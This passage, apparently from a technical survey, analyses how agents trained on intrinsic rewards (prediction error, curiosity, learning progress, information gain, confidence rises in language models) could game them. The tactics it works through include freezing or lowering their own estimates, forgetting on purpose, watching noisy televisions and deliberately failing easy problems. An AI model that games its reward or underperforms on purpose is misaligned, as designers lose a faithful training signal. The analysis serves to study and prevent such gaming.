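| Estimate stays at 10 | 0 | −9 | −9 |
| Estimate drops to 4 after arrival | 0 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| Estimate drops to 4, and arrival also counts it as 4 | −5.4 | −3.6 | −9 |

Lowering the estimate on arrival gains the agent 0.9 × (10 − 4) = 5.4, because the prediction error on entering the state is calculated with a value of 10, while the error on leaving it subtracts only 4.

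The last row of the table shows a way to close the gap. Bahrpeyma explains that Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that scores that change over time still cancel if the agent uses the same number for arriving at a state and leaving it. An agent breaks this pairing if it later recomputes the number for arrivals, for example when replaying stored experience, but keeps the old one for departures. Bahrpeyma adds a caution that applies to Gershman's agent. If the scores depend on the learner's own estimates, any guarantee covers a larger problem whose states include those estimates, so the best policies in the original task may not stay the same.

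Ordinary learning doesn't always break the pairing. A critic that stores a separate estimate for each state and learns one step at a time updates only the state the agent has just left. The estimate for the agent's current state stays the same until the agent leaves it, so the terms still cancel. This fails when a step leaves the agent in the same state, or when the critic is a neural network, because updating the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for others.

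Daswani and Leike's optimist stays in a state that pays 2 at every step. It initially values the state at 0, and its discount factor γ is 0.5. If it never learns, its discounted prediction errors from then on add up to 4. With a learning rate of 0.1 they add up to 3.81, and with a learning rate of 1 only 2.67, because the estimate rises between each arrival in the state and the next departure. An agent that maximises prediction error therefore has an incentive not to learn the state's true value.

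### How hard is it to game?

Gershman argues that expected prediction error resists self-deception because an agent that made everything rewarding would drive it to zero.

If an agent makes every state give a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, every state has a value of 10. If the agent's estimate of that value starts at 0, U starts at 10 and reaches 0 only when the estimate has caught up. If the estimate is frozen at 0, U stays at 10. So the argument about making everything rewarding requires an estimate that learns, but the cancellation requires a fixed estimate. A slowly changing estimate roughly satisfies both, but the slower it changes, the longer the agent benefits from self-deception. An agent that could raise the reward again each time its estimate caught up would keep getting positive prediction errors. Gershman's goals rule that out because their rewards can only be 0 or 1.

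An agent could also try to stay surprised by learning more slowly. Suppose the delivery agent takes the side road on every trip, for a return of 13, but values the fork at 9. After each trip, the critic moves this estimate a tenth of the way towards the return. The surprises are 4, 3.6, 3.24 and so on, which add up to 40 if later trips count as much as earlier ones. With a learning rate of 0.01, they add up to 400. The slower critic doesn't reduce the agent's reward, because the agent already takes the best road. Slow learning would reduce the reward if the agent relied on the same estimates to find that road, as Q-learning does. A policy-gradient learner doesn't rely on them in this way, so it could keep a slow critic and lose little reward.

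Could the agent steer its estimate down by driving badly for a while? With a constant learning rate, each update moves the estimate by the learning rate times the error. The errors from any series of trips therefore add up to

(final estimate − first estimate) / learning rate

Suppose the highway always returned 9. An agent that drove on it until the estimate at the fork fell from 13 to 9 would collect errors totalling −40, then +40 after going back to the side road. The errors cancel over the whole cycle, so the agent gives up reward on the highway without any net gain in prediction error. If later trips count for less, the cycle is a net loss because the negative errors come first.

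This protection disappears if the agent learns from good and bad news at different rates. With a learning rate of 0.2 for bad news and 0.1 for good news, the same cycle produces a total of 20 in negative prediction error and 40 in positive prediction error. An agent that could set its own learning rates would therefore gain by learning quickly from bad news and slowly from good news.

An agent that can write its estimates directly can lower v(s₀) before it starts, which raises U by the same amount. It could also rewrite its estimates as it goes, so that each state is valued at 10 when it is the next state and at 4 once the agent reaches it. Every step then gives an error of 0.9 × 10 − 4 = +5, and the discounted total is 50 even if no reward ever comes. Gershman's argument doesn't cover this case, because the agent hasn't made anything more rewarding and a policy stored separately from the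 estimates keeps working.

A designer could instead measure prediction errors against a copy of the estimate that the agent can't edit. Gershman compares this frozen copy to target networks, the lagging copies of a critic that many algorithms use to stabilise training. The copy restores the cancellation while it stays fixed. But the program has to refresh it eventually, or the agent would keep pursuing the same outcomes indefinitely, and an agent that could edit the original estimate would have an incentive to lower it just before the refresh.

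### The most underrated goal wins

For a fixed goal, the agent's actions don't change the starting estimate. When the agent chooses between goals, each goal has its own starting estimate, and the agent picks the goal with the largest gap between its true value and that estimate.

| Goal | True value | Estimate | Expected prediction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Achievable but underrated | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.4 |
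| Impossible, and known to be | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrated | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

The agent picks the underrated goal even though the mastered one is worth more. Gershman argues that this leads agents to choose goals that are neither too easy nor too hard. However, an easy goal scores zero only if the agent already knows that it is easy. If its estimates for unfamiliar goals start near 0, and success at one easy goal teaches it nothing about the next, it could keep generating prediction errors indefinitely by choosing new trivial goals.

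The agent also needs a way to tell which goals it underrates. If v is its best prediction, it can't also expect a better outcome, or it would already have raised v. It needs a second source of information, such as a record of past surprises or a forecast of how much its policy will improve. Gershman says that the agent must anticipate which goals will bring positive errors, but concedes that the proposal isn't yet a full algorithm. Even with a second source, choosing the highest of several noisy estimates favours overestimates, so the agent would tend to pick goals for which it had exaggerated the gap between v and the expected outcome.

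In *Biasing Exploration towards Positive Error for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Parker and Sheppard (2025) built the method that Gershman considers closest to this proposal. Their agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value. When it explores, it favours actions whose most recent prediction error was high. It stores these errors separately from the values, and the preference fades as the value estimates improve. On a task with ten options of unknown average reward, 1,000 such agents averaged a reward of 7.2 per choice by the end, compared with 6.5 for agents that explored at random. In a small maze with a nearby exit and a better one further away, they averaged over 3.8 out of a best possible score of 4, while the random explorers averaged below zero. They learned faster on two of three control tasks and tied on the third.

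These agents use surprise to guide exploration and otherwise choose actions by value, so they have little reason to keep their estimates low. Parker and Sheppard warn that an agent could miss a distant reward if a nearby one produced larger errors and exploration declined too soon. Other methods seek out errors of either sign. Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025), in *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization*, found such training unstable, partly because the errors change as the agent learns. They gave the agent a summary of its current estimates to help it adjust to those changes.

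Gershman's agent may also return to a goal after its estimate for that goal has faded. Suppose the estimate for the mastered goal fades from 0.9 to 0.4 while the agent pursues other things, although it still remembers how to reach the goal. The expected prediction error rises to 0.5, the highest in the table, so the agent pursues the goal again. The cancellation within each pursuit doesn't prevent this, because the estimate falls between pursuits. If the skill has faded too, returning at least gives the agent some practice. If only the estimate has faded, the agent has entered the kind of loop that Gershman's criteria are meant to exclude, and an agent that could forget on purpose would have a reason to do so.

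An agent can also accumulate positive errors by abandoning goals halfway, without ever reaching one. Suppose the estimate for a goal is 0.2 where the agent stands and 0.8 one step closer. With γ = 0.9, that step gives an error of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.52. If the agent then switches to another goal, with an estimate of 0.2 from its new position and 0.8 one step on, it can collect 0.52 again. Gershman's U follows each pursuit to the end, so quitting early doesn't increase it. But an agent that learned from the errors it actually experienced might learn to do this. The remedy is to count a goal's estimate as zero when the agent abandons it, as one would when a task ends. This subtracts 0.72 and leaves −0.2, which is a return of 0 minus the starting estimate of 0.2.

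### Mixing in plain value

Once an agent has learned every value correctly, all its goals have an expected prediction error of 0 and it has no reason to prefer one to another. Gershman therefore suggests a mixture, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)v

At α = 0 the agent maximises only surprise, and at α = 1 only value. For a fixed goal and a frozen estimate, α doesn't change which policy is best, but it does affect which goal the agent chooses. In the table above, the mastered goal scores 0.9α and the underrated one 0.4 + 0.1α, so an agent with α above 0.5 returns to the mastered goal, which is the repetition the proposal was meant to prevent.

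The lower the weight α, the more an agent gains from deceiving itself. Lowering the starting estimate by x raises the mixture by (1 − α)x, so the agent gains whenever this exceeds the value it loses by doing so. With α = 0.75, cutting an estimate from 8 to 0 raises the mixture by 2, so the agent would accept any loss of value smaller than 2. If estimates can fall without limit, a large enough fall outweighs any loss of value for every α below 1. Restricting estimates to the range of possible returns would cap the gain, since no goal can truly be worth less than 0.

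Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, trained agents on a reward of almost the same form:

r + η[γv(s′) − v(s)]

With η = 1 − α, this is the step-by-step version of Gershman's mixture, except that Adamczyk and colleagues' agent learns v from the altered reward, whereas Gershman's v predicts the ordinary reward. At η = 1 the altered reward is the prediction error, so v has to predict the sum of its own prediction errors, which is V − v. Setting v = V − v shows that the estimate settles at half the true value V. In general it settles at V/(1 + η), and the agent still ranks its actions correctly.

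The value estimate may never settle. In a task with a single step, a reward of 13 and η = 1, full updates move the estimate from 0 to 13 and back indefinitely, while half-sized updates settle at 6.5 after one step. Adamczyk and colleagues proved convergence only for η below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.05 at γ = 0.9. In Gershman's terms, the proof covers agents with α above roughly 0.95, whose objective is almost entirely value. Adamczyk and colleagues also found a leftover term like the one derived above, proportional to the change in the next state's estimate between updates, and used it to show that no fixed bonus could reproduce their method.

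In practice, much larger values of η worked. On 40 Atari games, Adamczyk and colleagues compared an ordinary Q-learning network with versions using six values of η from 0.5 to 10. The best value for each game improved the score by more than 10% in 21 games and lowered it in 6. Some of that improvement probably comes from picking the best of six values after only five runs of each. Across all games, the best value was around 2, above η = 1, which corresponds to pure prediction error. Like Dubey and colleagues' Q-learners, none of these agents could plan to lower its own estimates.

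## Curiosity and learning-progress rewards

Reinforcement learning works poorly when rewards are rare, because an agent that never finds a reward has nothing to learn from. Designers often add an intrinsic reward, computed from the agent's own predictions or learning, to keep the agent exploring. This reward compares what happens with what the agent already knows, so the agent can raise it by learning something, but sometimes also by staying ignorant or forgetting.

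### The noisy television

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents with no reward except

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is the current image, a is the action, φ(x′) is a compact numerical description of the next image, and f is a network that learns to predict that description. The reward for a familiar scene falls as the network improves, which pushes the agent towards things it hasn't seen. With one type of description, the agents scored more points than random play in 75% of 48 Atari games, although they were not trained on the points. One reason is that dying sends the agent back to the start of the game, which it can already predict, so dying earns little reward.

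The method fails when the next image is random. Suppose a television has a single pixel that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25 at every step. In a new corridor, the error might start at 1 and fall by 10% with each visit, for a total that approaches 10. After 40 steps, the television has given as much reward as the corridor ever will. The agent gets this reward without changing its predictor, by exploiting an error that training cannot remove.

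Burda and colleagues tested this in a nine-room maze that rewarded only reaching the goal in the farthest room. Agents with that reward alone never found the goal, while agents that also had the curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably with enough training.

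According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the noisy TV problem emerged soon after the original curiosity rewards of 1991, and the first proposed remedy was to reward prediction errors that shrink over time. A later remedy described images only by the features that help identify the agent's last action. This hides noise that the agent doesn't control, but it fails if the agent can change the channel. Another method, random network distillation, has the agent predict a fixed random function of an image it can already see. The reward soon fades for a television that repeats a few images, but *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that one with an endless supply of new images could trap the agent forever.

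*BAMDP Shaping* describes television-watching as reward hacking and suggests rewarding the agent for changes in the prediction error, which makes the reward path-independent. The agent then earns a reward once for turning towards the television and loses it when it turns away.

### Exploring by value error

Image prediction rewards every surprise, whether or not it matters for the task. Simmons-Edler, Eisner and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Prediction Error as an Exploration Objective in Deep RL*, instead rewarded the size of the error in the agent's value estimates:

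r = |δ|

Taking the absolute value stops successive errors from cancelling. For the delivery agent that values the fork at 5 and the jam at 10, driving into the jam gave a signed total of −5. With absolute values, the total is 4 + 9 = 13, the same as for the clear highway and more than the 8 for the side road. An overrated state rewards the agent twice, once on arrival and once when the expected reward fails to come.

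Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained two sets of value estimates side by side, one to guide an explorer that sought out errors and one to learn the task. A quarter of the task learner's training data came from the explorer, so the errors it found also helped correct the task learner's estimates. In a simulated running task that gave no reward until the robot had moved 5 units forward, this method reached higher rewards than earlier published methods. A version that used a single policy for both jobs found reward quickly but ended with less.

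Late in training, after the explorer had learned to collect high rewards, it began to stop just short of the 5-unit line or jump back and forth across it. This earned less task reward but produced larger value errors. The states near the line were no longer new, so an agent seeking novelty would have had no reason to stay there. The explorer was getting more of the quantity it maximised by doing worse at the task, which fits the definition of gaming a baseline. The gaming was useful here because it gave the task learner more examples from the boundary where reward began.

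Adding up absolute errors can also discourage an agent from finishing. Suppose reaching the goal gives an error of 5 and ends the episode, while wandering about gives an error of 0.2 at every step. With γ = 0.99, endless wandering is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20. Griesbach and D'Eramo therefore replaced the sum with the single largest discounted error along the route:

Q(s, a) = max(r, γ max Q(s′, a′))

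Wandering is then worth only 0.2, so the agent heads for the goal. Crossing the same boundary repeatedly also no longer earns anything extra. But a large error that never shrinks would still attract the agent. Griesbach and D'Eramo say that value errors indicate something left to learn, especially in deterministic environments.

### Scoring both compressors on the same history

Learning progress removes the appeal of a noisy television by rewarding a fall in error instead of the error itself. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, measures this fall through data compression. A program that has found a pattern in its observations can store them in fewer bits. The agent keeps its whole history h, and its reward for an update is the number of bits saved:

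r = C(old compressor, h) − C(new compressor, h)

The agent earns a reward only for data with a pattern that it can learn but hasn't yet learned. It gets no reward for a dark room, because its compressor has nothing left to learn about it, or for white noise, because no compressor can shorten it.

Schmidhuber specifies that the old and new compressors must be compared on the same history. Suppose an agent watches 100 random black or white frames, which take 1 bit each to store, and then stares at a blank wall for 100 frames, which take almost none. If the program compared the bits the old compressor needs for the first 100 frames with the bits the new one needs for the last 100, the agent would get a reward of about 100 bits just for turning to the wall. When both compressors are tested on all 200 frames, each needs about 100 bits, so the reward is zero.

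The agent can still increase its reward under this formula by learning a rule later. Suppose a rule saves 1 bit per observation. A compressor that finds the rule after 100 observations gets a reward of 100, and one that finds it after 200 gets 200. A compressor that finds the rule at 100, loses it at once and finds it again at 200 gets 100 − 100 + 200 = 200. Relearning adds more reward than forgetting removed because the history has grown.

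In Schmidhuber's design, the agent can do little to exploit this, because it chooses only its actions and a separate algorithm improves the compressor using the stored history. An agent that could delay or undo the compressor's updates would have a reason to do so, like the agent with a slow critic in the previous section.

### Skills lost and relearned

Success rates provide a simpler measure of progress. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained an agent to obtain any of 107 items on request in the video game Minecraft (*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, 2021). For each item, a program kept a fast and a slow running average of the agent's success and treated the difference between them as learning progress. It concentrated its requests on the items with the most progress.

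Before taking the difference, the program transformed each success rate p by

f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

This gives more weight to early-stage skills. A rise from 10% to 20% counts as 0.19, while a rise from 60% to 70% counts as 0.02.

One version counted only improvements. At its peak, the agent succeeded more than 5% of the time on 79 items, but that number repeatedly fell sharply and then recovered. Kanitscheider and colleagues explain the cycles with an example. If the agent gets better at finding saplings, the program requests them more often, so the agent spends more time on the surface, improves at other surface items, and gets more requests for those too. Meanwhile it forgets how to mine. Because the program doesn't count declines, it doesn't respond until the agent happens to improve underground again, after about 1,000 to 2,000 training updates. The skills then return quickly,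 which suggests that the network had kept much of what it needed.

Taking the absolute value of the difference fixed this, because the agent then also practiced items on which its performance was declining. It learned 82 items without such cycles. An agent trained on evenly distributed requests, with the same exploration bonus, learned about 70. Each figure comes from a single run, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors.

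The cycles of forgetting were drift, since nothing in this system was optimized to produce them. The agent earned rewards for obtaining items, not for progress, and the program chose requests with a fixed formula that it never adjusted to increase the measured progress. The remedy also depends on this arrangement. If an agent instead earned its reward from measured progress and let a skill fall from 50% to 0 before relearning it, the three ways of measuring progress would give it the following rewards, ignoring the transformation above.

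| What counts as progress | Forgetting | Relearning | Whole cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improvements only | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Change in either direction | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Signed change | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

Absolute progress stopped the cycles when it guided a fixed curriculum, but an agent that maximised it would get twice as much reward from them.

One of the agent's rewards, an exploration bonus, did depend on its past failures. The agent earned it by collecting items that it could not yet reliably obtain on request. An item lost its bonus when the success rate passed 10% and regained it if the rate fell back below 10%. An agent that planned across its own training could therefore keep a bonus by failing requests on purpose. Ordinary training would hardly reinforce this, because it credits an action for rewards that come soon afterwards, and a single failure barely changes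 a running average of many attempts.

Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2019), in *CURIOUS*, had earlier used absolute progress with a simulated robot arm that chose its own goals, such as pushing a cube or stacking two. The program regularly tested the arm on each kind of goal and compared its recent success rate with an earlier one. With N kinds of goal, it chose kind i with probability

ε/N + (1 − ε) |LPᵢ| / Σ |LPⱼ|

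Here LP is the change in the success rate and ε is the share of random practice. The arm returned to skills it was forgetting. The agent chose its own goals, but it used a fixed formula, so it couldn't learn to favour skills that were easy to forget.

Curiosity rewards based on prediction errors can also return when the predictor forgets. Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, tracked the reward from random network distillation for the opening image of the Atari game Jamesbond. The agent sees this image at the start of every episode, so the reward for it should fall, but it kept rising during training. As the agent survived longer, the predictor trained on more later scenes between episode starts and gradually forgot the opening image.

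Hwang and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small grid world. The error at the starting point fell when episodes had a fixed length and rose when episodes grew longer. In a different task, they also measured how much forgetting matters, using a reward based on visit counts for each observation. The average task reward reached 0.6 without forgetting, but was almost zero when the counts shrank by 0.1% at every iteration.

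Their remedy gives each part of the environment its own predictor. When the prediction error jumps, the program stores the current predictor and starts a new one, and it reloads the old one when the agent returns to a similar scene. An agent that understood its predictor could earn more reward by staying away from a place until the predictor forgot it, then returning. But the predictor can forget without any such plan, as it did in the grid-world experiment, where the agent moved at random.

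### Surprise without information

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) asks whether an agent that perfectly maximises an intrinsic reward would gather the most informative experience available. It compares two policies by their agents' records. If a program could use the first agent's record to simulate what the second would have seen, in every possible world and without information about which world it is in, then the first agent has missed nothing that the second could have learned. If this simulation is possible but the reverse is not, the first agent has explored strictly better.

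The main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. The agent's first action permanently selects one of two modes, inspection or play. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display off. Play mode does not reveal this, but it keeps the display on, showing a digit that the agent controls with buttons and a colour that changes at random. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes.

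Inspecting is strictly better than playing. An agent that inspects already knows the rule the display follows, so it can simulate the display, and it can copy the alarm observations from its own record. An agent that plays can't recover the answer it skipped. The alarm might still ring later, however long it has been silent, so in at least one possible world the agent's guess is wrong at least half the time.

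Yet several common rewards favour play. One rewards surprise, measured as −log₂ of the probability the agent assigned to its observation. The first observation gives 2 bits on average in either mode, because four outcomes are equally likely. After that, each random colour in play mode gives 1 bit, while the dark display gives none. Surprises from the alarm don't reverse this ranking, so every policy that maximises discounted surprise skips inspection. A bonus for rarely seen observations also favours play over any horizon of at least 64 steps. Empowerment, a reward for being able to influence future observations, favours play too, because the buttons still control the digit.

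Rewards for changes in the agent's beliefs about the alarm do better. The colours carry no information about the alarm, so they produce no reward. Viteri and colleagues studied four such rewards, and all four favour inspection whenever later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

Without discounting, two of them stop distinguishing the policies. The prior puts half its probability on an alarm that never rings and the rest on delays that are each half as likely as the one before, which gives 2 bits of uncertainty. Over unlimited time, an agent that only listens removes all of this uncertainty on average, so inspecting and playing both earn a total information gain of 2 bits. The listening agent still has some expected uncertainty at every finite time, but the infinite total doesn't reflect that.

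### Three bits one at a time, or four at once

A second example distinguishes the four rewards. There are 16 possible worlds, one for each string of four bits, and the agent initially assigns each a probability of 1/16. Its first action either reveals all four bits at once or starts a sequence that reveals three bits one at a time and never the fourth.

| Reward for a change in belief | Four bits at once | Three bits one at a time |
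| --- | --- | --- |
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Brier: sum of squared changes | 0.9375 | 0.4375 |
| Absolute: sum of absolute changes | 1.875 | 3 |
| Hellinger: sum of squared changes in square roots | 1.5 | 1.76 |

An agent can get a larger absolute reward by learning less. If it learns all four bits at once, the probability of the true world rises from 1/16 to 1, a change of 15/16. The probabilities of the other 15 worlds each fall from 1/16 to 0, which adds another 15/16, for a total reward of 1.875. If it learns only the first bit, the probabilities of eight worlds rise from 1/16 to 1/8 and the other eight fall to 0. Each group changes by 1/2, so the reward is 1. Learning the second and third bits one at a time adds 1 each, for a total of 3 with the fourth bit still unknown. A single update can never give a reward above 2, because the probabilities that rise can gain at most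 1 in total and the others can lose at most 1.

The Brier reward, named after a score for weather forecasts, squares the changes. Learning everything at once pays

(15/16)² + 15 × (1/16)² = 240/256 = 0.9375

The three separate bits yield rewards of 1/16, 1/8 and 1/4, in that order, for a total of 0.4375. Later bits yield larger rewards because fewer worlds remain and each has a higher probability.

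Information gain and the Brier reward rank the options correctly because their average totals depend only on the agent's starting and final beliefs, so revealing the information in stages can't raise them. The average Brier reward for an update equals the rise in the sum of squared probabilities. That sum starts at 16 × (1/16)² = 1/16. It ends at 1 if the agent knows the world and at 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2 if two worlds remain, so the average totals are again 15/16 and 7/16. The average absolute and Hellinger rewards don't equal the rise in any such score, so their totals also depend on the route. Both still favour three bits when later rewards are discounted with γ = 0.9.

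This protection requires beliefs to change only in response to evidence. Suppose the agent had learned all four bits, and then a fault wiped its memory and reset every probability to 1/16. The Brier reward would give the agent 0.9375 for the wipe, because squared changes are never negative, and another 0.9375 when it learned the bits again. A reward equal to the actual change in the sum of squares would subtract 0.9375 for the wipe and add it back on relearning. The two rewards have the same average while the agent updates correctly, but only the second prevents it from gaining reward by forgetting and relearning.

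Viteri and colleagues prove a general version of the positive result. Any strict improvement in exploration raises the total reward if there are finitely many worlds, the agent gives each a positive probability, and its reward tracks a strictly convex score of its beliefs. Information gain and the Brier reward are both rewards of this kind.

Compression progress doesn't have the same guarantee. In another example, one of two buttons reveals an unknown bit, the other produces a coin flip, and every later observation repeats the first. A compressor designed without information about which button is which receives the same distribution of records in both arrangements, so in at least one of them, a policy with the highest possible total reward presses the uninformative button. A compressor designed for a known arrangement might score the records differently.

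For infinite sets of worlds, Viteri and colleagues construct a score directly from how well one policy's records can simulate others. The score rises with every strict improvement, but no general algorithm can compute it. They also planned three-step policies for 22 small sets of worlds and tested how well the resulting records could simulate four-step ones. A finite version of their score beat the Brier reward in 18 cases, tied in two and lost in two, but it had no wins in an earlier benchmark. All these results concern the best policies for each reward, not the policies that training would find.

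### Paying a task setter for difficulty

Some language models now generate their own training problems, so training can influence how difficult the problems are. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both set programming problems and solve them. *LongZero* (2026) describes a related system, R-Zero, in which a challenger and a solver develop together.

In Absolute Zero, the solver attempts each problem several times. If p̂ is the share of attempts that succeed, the setter's reward is

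1 − p̂, or 0 if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds

Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring problems of moderate difficulty, but the formula pays most for rare successes. One success in eight attempts pays 0.875, while four in eight pay 0.5. The setter can't choose p̂ exactly, because luck affects the attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and there are n attempts, the average reward is

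1 − p − (1 − p)ⁿ

This peaks at p = 0.5 for two attempts, about 0.26 for eight and about 0.17 for sixteen. More attempts make it safer to set harder problems, because the solver is less likely to fail every attempt.

The solver's success rate is a poor guide to what it can still learn. Kanitscheider and colleagues give the example of collecting jungle wood when the agent starts in a jungle only 20% of the time. Its success rate stays at 20% even after it has mastered the task. Like a noisy television, such a task would keep rewarding the setter when the solver had nothing left to learn. With eight attempts, the setter's average reward would be 0.63, close to the maximum of 0.65.

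A designer could instead give the setter a reward of 1 − 2|p̂ − 0.5|, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. The setter could then earn nearly the full reward by asking for the result of a coin flip or writing a question with two equally plausible readings. The risk grows if the solver's own majority vote supplies the answer key, as in some of the label-free methods that *LongZero* describes. This reward would then steer the setter towards questions where the vote is close and the key is least reliable.

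Absolute Zero avoids an unreliable answer key by running code. In one type of task, the setter writes a program and an input, Python computes the output, and the solver must predict it. Practice can't improve the solver's predictions of a random output, so the filter on proposed tasks has to exclude programs that produce one. Even with a correct key, the reward measures difficulty, and a long, tedious calculation can be difficult without teaching the solver much.

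Because the same model plays both roles, it could also change the setter's reward by failing on purpose. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one in the right format. Zhao and colleagues' overall objective adds the setter's reward to the solver's, multiplied by a weight λ. Leaving aside the cases where every attempt succeeds or fails, the average total for a problem is

(1 − p) + λ(1.5p − 0.5)

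If λ is below 2/3, the total rises as p falls, so a model that maximised the total would gain by answering some of its own easy problems wrongly. But training rewards each response according to its own role. A wrong answer earns the solver −0.5 regardless of its effect on the setter's reward, so the update discourages it.

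## Language models rewarded for a rise in their own confidence

Information gain rewards an agent for changing its beliefs, without checking them against a known answer. If the designer has the answer, a program can measure the probability the agent assigns to that answer before and after each step, and reward any increase. Language models suit this method because they compute a probability for every possible next word. But both probabilities come from the same model, so it could also earn a larger reward by assigning the answer a lower probability before the step.

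### Twenty questions

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained language models to play 20 Questions, a game in which the agent has to find a secret word by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. A second language model answers them. After each answer, a program takes the conversation so far, adds the words "Is the secret", and reads off the probability b that the agent gives to the secret word. The change in confidence is

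log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁

Doubling the probability raises its natural log by 0.69, whether the probability goes from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.4 to 0.8. A reward equal to the change in the log would depend only on the starting and final probabilities, so revealing the word in stages would earn no more than revealing it at once.

Auzina and colleagues' method, ΔBelief-RL, replaces negative changes with zero, which they call clipping. The reward for a turn is

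rₜ = outcome + λ max(log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁, 0) − penalties

The outcome is worth 2 if the agent eventually finds the word. The penalties are 0.05 for every turn, 1 for a repeated question and 5 for an invalid one. The table shows the share of new words that the agents found in a test.

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example games only | 10.0% | 13.3% |
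| Then reinforcement learning on outcome and penalties | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| The same, plus rises in confidence | 24.8% | 33.7% |

An appendix to the paper gives 35.7% for the last figure. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model without this training, found 14.4% of the words. The test measures only the words found, not confidence, so the agents did get better at the game, though the reward may also have encouraged other behavior.

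The confidence reward needed a small weight, λ. Training worked best at λ = 0.1, was also stable at 0.05, and collapsed at 0.5 or more. The raw changes in log-probability ranged from about −22 to 24, so the model could earn up to about 2.4 from a single question at λ = 0.1, more than the 2 it earned for winning, and up to about 12 at λ = 0.5.

Clipping gives up path-independence, but Auzina and colleagues found that it trained the model noticeably better than using the raw changes, squeezing them into a fixed range, or measuring them against a slowly updated copy of the model. They explain that the raw changes included large negative values, which could outweigh the reward for winning.

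### What clipping permits

Suppose the agent's log-probability for the secret word rises from −5 to −4, falls back to −5, and rises to −4 again. The rewards before multiplying by λ are as follows.

| Change in log-probability | Unclipped reward | Clipped reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −5 to −4 | +1 | +1 |
| −4 to −5 | −1 | 0 |
| −5 to −4 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | +1 | +2 |

Each further fall and recovery adds 1 to the clipped total and nothing to the unclipped one, because clipping counts gains and ignores losses. Loss aversion in people is the opposite bias, giving losses more weight than gains.

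With the weights that Auzina and colleagues used, a cycle of this size only breaks even. It earns 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and incurs a penalty of 0.05 for each of its two turns. A swing of 10 would earn 1.0 for the same penalty. If the agent is going to lose anyway, the game lasts 20 turns whatever it does, so the turn penalty doesn't discourage cycling.

The exploit requires the agent's confidence in the right word to fall. That should never happen if the answers are truthful and the agent reasons correctly, because a true answer can rule out only wrong words. In practice, both the answering model and the agent make mistakes. Auzina and colleagues measured falls of up to 22, and in a customer-service conversation they reproduce, the simulated customer's car keeps changing between a Honda and a Toyota.

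However, an agent would have to plan several turns ahead to gain from a deliberate cycle, and training does little to encourage such plans. The program compares each turn's reward with the rewards of other games at the same turn, and a question gets no credit for later rises in confidence. A question that lowers the agent's confidence earns zero from the confidence term, even if it sets up a large recovery.

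Clipping can distort the choice of a single question without any planning. Suppose one question always raises the log-probability by 1, while another is equally likely to raise it by 3 or lower it by 3. Their average rewards are 1 and 0 without clipping. Clipping counts falls as zero, which lifts the second question's average reward to 1.5, so training would favour it even though it doesn't raise the log-probability on average.

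Without clipping, the agent's earlier belief would be an ordinary baseline, fixed before the agent writes its question. Lowering it would not favour one question over another, except through the division by the group's standard deviation. Clipping removes this protection because the earlier belief then determines which outcomes count as zero.

The training curves give some evidence against cycling. The number of questions per game and the share of repeated questions both fell, and they fell faster with the confidence reward than in the outcome-only runs, even though both kinds of run penalised them. This isn't conclusive, since an agent can lose and regain confidence without repeating a question, and games also get shorter because the agent wins more of them.

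In the 4-billion-parameter model, confidence in the right word rose further over the course of a game than in the other versions. Repeatedly raising and lowering confidence would not by itself produce that result. The smaller model's confidence curve stayed close to that of the model trained only on example games, although the smaller model found more than twice as many words. A direct test would compare the sum of the clipped rises in each game with the net rise from start to finish. If the gap widened during training, that would suggest the agent was earning reward from swings in its confidence.

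### Predicting with and without a thought

The reference point can also be what the model would have predicted without reasoning. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, used this idea to teach reasoning on ordinary text. At a chosen point in a document, the model writes a short thought and then predicts the next word. The reward is

r = log p(word | text, thought) − log p̄(word | text)

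The second probability comes from a copy of the model that is given the text but not the thought. After each update, the program sets the copy's parameters to 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the model's current ones. No gradient runs through the reward, and the updates change the probabilities of only the words in the thought.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues say they made the copy lag behind the model "to mitigate reward hacking". They argue that the improving model would move too far from a frozen copy for the comparison to be useful, while a copy with no lag would push the difference towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies. One such strategy would be to get worse at predicting without first generating a thought, which would make any thought look more helpful. A lagging copy would only delay the benefit of this strategy, because after about 690 updates it would have moved halfway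 to the model's new behaviour.

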